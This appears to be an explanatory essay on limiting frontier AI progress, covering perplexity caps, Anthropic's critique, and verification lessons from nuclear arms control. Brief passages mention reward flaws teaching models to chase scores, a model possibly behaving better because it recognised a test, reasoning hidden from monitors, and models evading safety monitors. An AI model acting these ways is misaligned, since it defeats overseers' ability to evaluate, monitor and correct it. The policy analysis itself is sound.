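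Pachocki wants developers to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

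Perplexity summarises broad ability in one number, and unlike on many benchmarks, models do not quickly reach the maximum score. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that companies' scores are difficult to compare because companies use different test data and divide text into pieces differently. An independent body could reduce this problem by testing every company's models on the same data.

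### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the exchange of data and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

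His main objection was that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

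A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining as one weakness of his proposal.

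Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds elsewhere, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap led companies to shift more effort to reinforcement learning.

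Kaplan also warned that companies under a cap would have little reason to keep pretraining loss an accurate measure of a model's capability. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer could let the score look worse than the model was at almost no cost. But to make a finished model's capability score look worse, the developer would have to sell a worse product or mislead its auditors.

Finally, Kaplan argued that a cap could push companies towards smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Flaws in the rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models given the same training after pretraining, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise a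 test and may have behaved better for that reason. Conversely, OpenAI worries that stronger pretraining will let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, leaving monitors unable to read it. Kaplan acknowledged this risk but expected the monitors to improve as well.

In 1969 Gerard Smith had similarly warned that a partial freeze would divert the arms race into whatever it did not cover. A cap could also make breakout easier. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that companies could not fully use, and a company that broke the limit could catch up quickly, much as the United States could have returned stored warheads to its submarines. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) raise this problem but still support a cap if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think the delay would be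 valuable and that companies could add other limits later.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to employees', would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to such evaluators. These measures are closer to the danger than compute is, but they require much more access, because a satellite can find a data centre but can't test a model's abilities, which requires running the model.

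### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Baker looked to nuclear arms control in 2023 for evidence on whether governments could verify AI agreements. He reviewed three groups of treaties.

| Treaties | How governments checked compliance |
|---|---|
| Non-proliferation treaties | States declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and monitor the sites. Intelligence agencies can alert them to undeclared sites |
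| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits | Satellites under every treaty; declarations and on-site inspections under the stronger ones |
| Nuclear test bans | About 300 sensor stations detect sound waves and particles from explosions |

Like the INF and START inspections, the strongest non-proliferation and test-ban systems have had no known major failure, though some weaker, earlier systems had them. The International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on sites governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. In every such case, the country gave up its programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon.

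The failures are especially relevant to AI. If a developer declares a cluster of chips, inspectors can visit it and check its records. It is much harder to establish that a country has no undeclared cluster. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, and came to rely on intelligence agencies and broader rights to visit suspect sites.

Baker was cautiously optimistic about rules for AI training that requires thousands of specialised chips. He thought that, with enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than ones governments had already managed. For example, companies might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union had given each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less.

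His optimism depended on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check how chips had been used without exposing private data, probably with mechanisms built into the chips. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly once they had the political will, just as all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had grown out of weaker ones.

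Neither preparation was complete by the end of 2026. Daley describes recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but the work did not test a whole system against a hostile government. The United States and China had announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither gives inspectors access to data centres. The disclosure about Claude's training compute also makes Baker's task harder, although he anticipated that governments would need to update any compute threshold as algorithms improved.

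### How proof of compliance exposes secrets

Daley summarises a more pessimistic explanation of why arms control is rare, from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. A state will sign only if it can see enough to know whether its rival is complying. But that access may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access exposes cheating without revealing too much else. Sometimes no such level exists, even when both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

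The problem is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where both permitted and prohibited work is done. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that whether this happens with a technology depends on how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into civilian life.

Missile silos are easy to recognise, so a rival can count them from orbit, and because they have no role in the civilian economy, counting them reveals few commercial secrets. Biotechnology is harder to inspect. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector trying to find out which may have to examine a company's most valuable processes. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, though disputes over biodefence and export controls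 also contributed.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are deeply integrated and often identical. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies would join to keep access to markets and government contracts.

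The cartel could make limits on military AI easier to verify. It would help less with a ban on superintelligence, because a model powerful enough to threaten other countries would be dangerous even if it were civilian. To verify such a ban, inspectors need to tell a prohibited training run from a permitted one, whoever is responsible for it.

Data centres are in some ways easier to monitor than biotechnology because they are large, use a lot of power and depend on chips that few companies can make. But the same cluster may run commercial services, academic research and intelligence work. To check a single training run, inspectors might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. Inspectors could also learn from the answers how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and how its best laboratory trains models.

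### Daley's case of declared training runs

Daley illustrates these problems with an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and could carry it out only under monitoring. The purpose would be to give each country warning of what the other was doing, without capping what either could build. This is a weaker bargain than the ABM Treaty, but it requires less of both sides.

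National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical body run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if the two did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

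Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. If one expected a lead in AI to be permanent and decisive, it would have little reason to warn its rival. Even if both wanted the agreement, he thinks it would face three problems, each of which can make the others worse.

Coe and Vaynman argue that information proving compliance is hard to separate from secrets. Better technology does not necessarily help, because an AI system that can find a prohibited run in a set of records can also extract much other information from them. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better tools. A cautious government would therefore share less, leaving its rival less certain of its compliance and more inclined to demand extra access.

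Governments also have to make a political decision about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

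An AI agreement would raise similar questions about how small an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. If companies declared 400 lawful runs a year and the monitoring system wrongly flagged one in 50, inspectors would have eight false alarms to investigate, each with a request to see sensitive records. They could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real violations. Opponents could call the investigations of false alarms spying and cite the missed violations as proof that the agreement did not work.

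Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term for a monitoring system that separates the answer inspectors need from everything else and lets the inspected country check what information left the site. A simple precedent is the covers that hid warhead designs from START I inspectors. Nothing equivalent exists yet for training runs. Chips might use cryptography to prove that a run stayed within a limit without revealing its details, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

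He also wants experts to test doubts about verification before negotiators argue over them. They would agree on the threats in advance, disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trusted would handle the sensitive tests. The model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The sensors work, but the treaty has never entered into force, so technical agreement did not guarantee a political one. AI is also changing too quickly to spend twenty years on the methods.

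### A silo, a radar and a data centre

Monitoring is useful only if it reveals a violation early enough for the other country to respond. The ABM Treaty's negotiators relied on large radars for this reason, but a data centre gives much less warning.

| | Missile silo | Large ABM-era radar | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible from a satellite | The silo, but not the warheads inside | The building, its size and the direction it faces | The building, its power supply and cooling, but not what the chips are computing |
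| Construction | Slow enough for satellites to observe | Several years | Months or years, but many already exist for lawful work |
| Remaining steps to breakout | Add warheads to the missile | Build launchers and interceptors | Train the model |
| Warning from outside | Long for a new silo, much less for added warheads | Years | Possibly none if an existing centre changes its work |

A country could begin a prohibited run in an existing commercial data centre, avoiding the construction work that might attract attention. The time available to respond would then depend mainly on how long the run took. The table below assumes H100 chips working at full speed. Real runs are slower, though newer chips are faster.

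| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

The Standing Consultative Commission met at least twice a year, which was often enough when radars took years to build. Inspectors who visited a data centre twice a year could miss a whole training run. An AI agreement would therefore need continuous monitoring, or chips that reported on a run in progress. Daley also calls for a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and for penalties that could start with closer inspection and rise to loss of market access.

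A violation discovered late would also be harder to reverse. Moscow took six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, but the delay did little military harm because the radar was unfinished and the Soviet government could still dismantle it. A laboratory could finish and copy a prohibited AI model within weeks, and inspectors who then shut down the data centre could not be sure they had found every copy.
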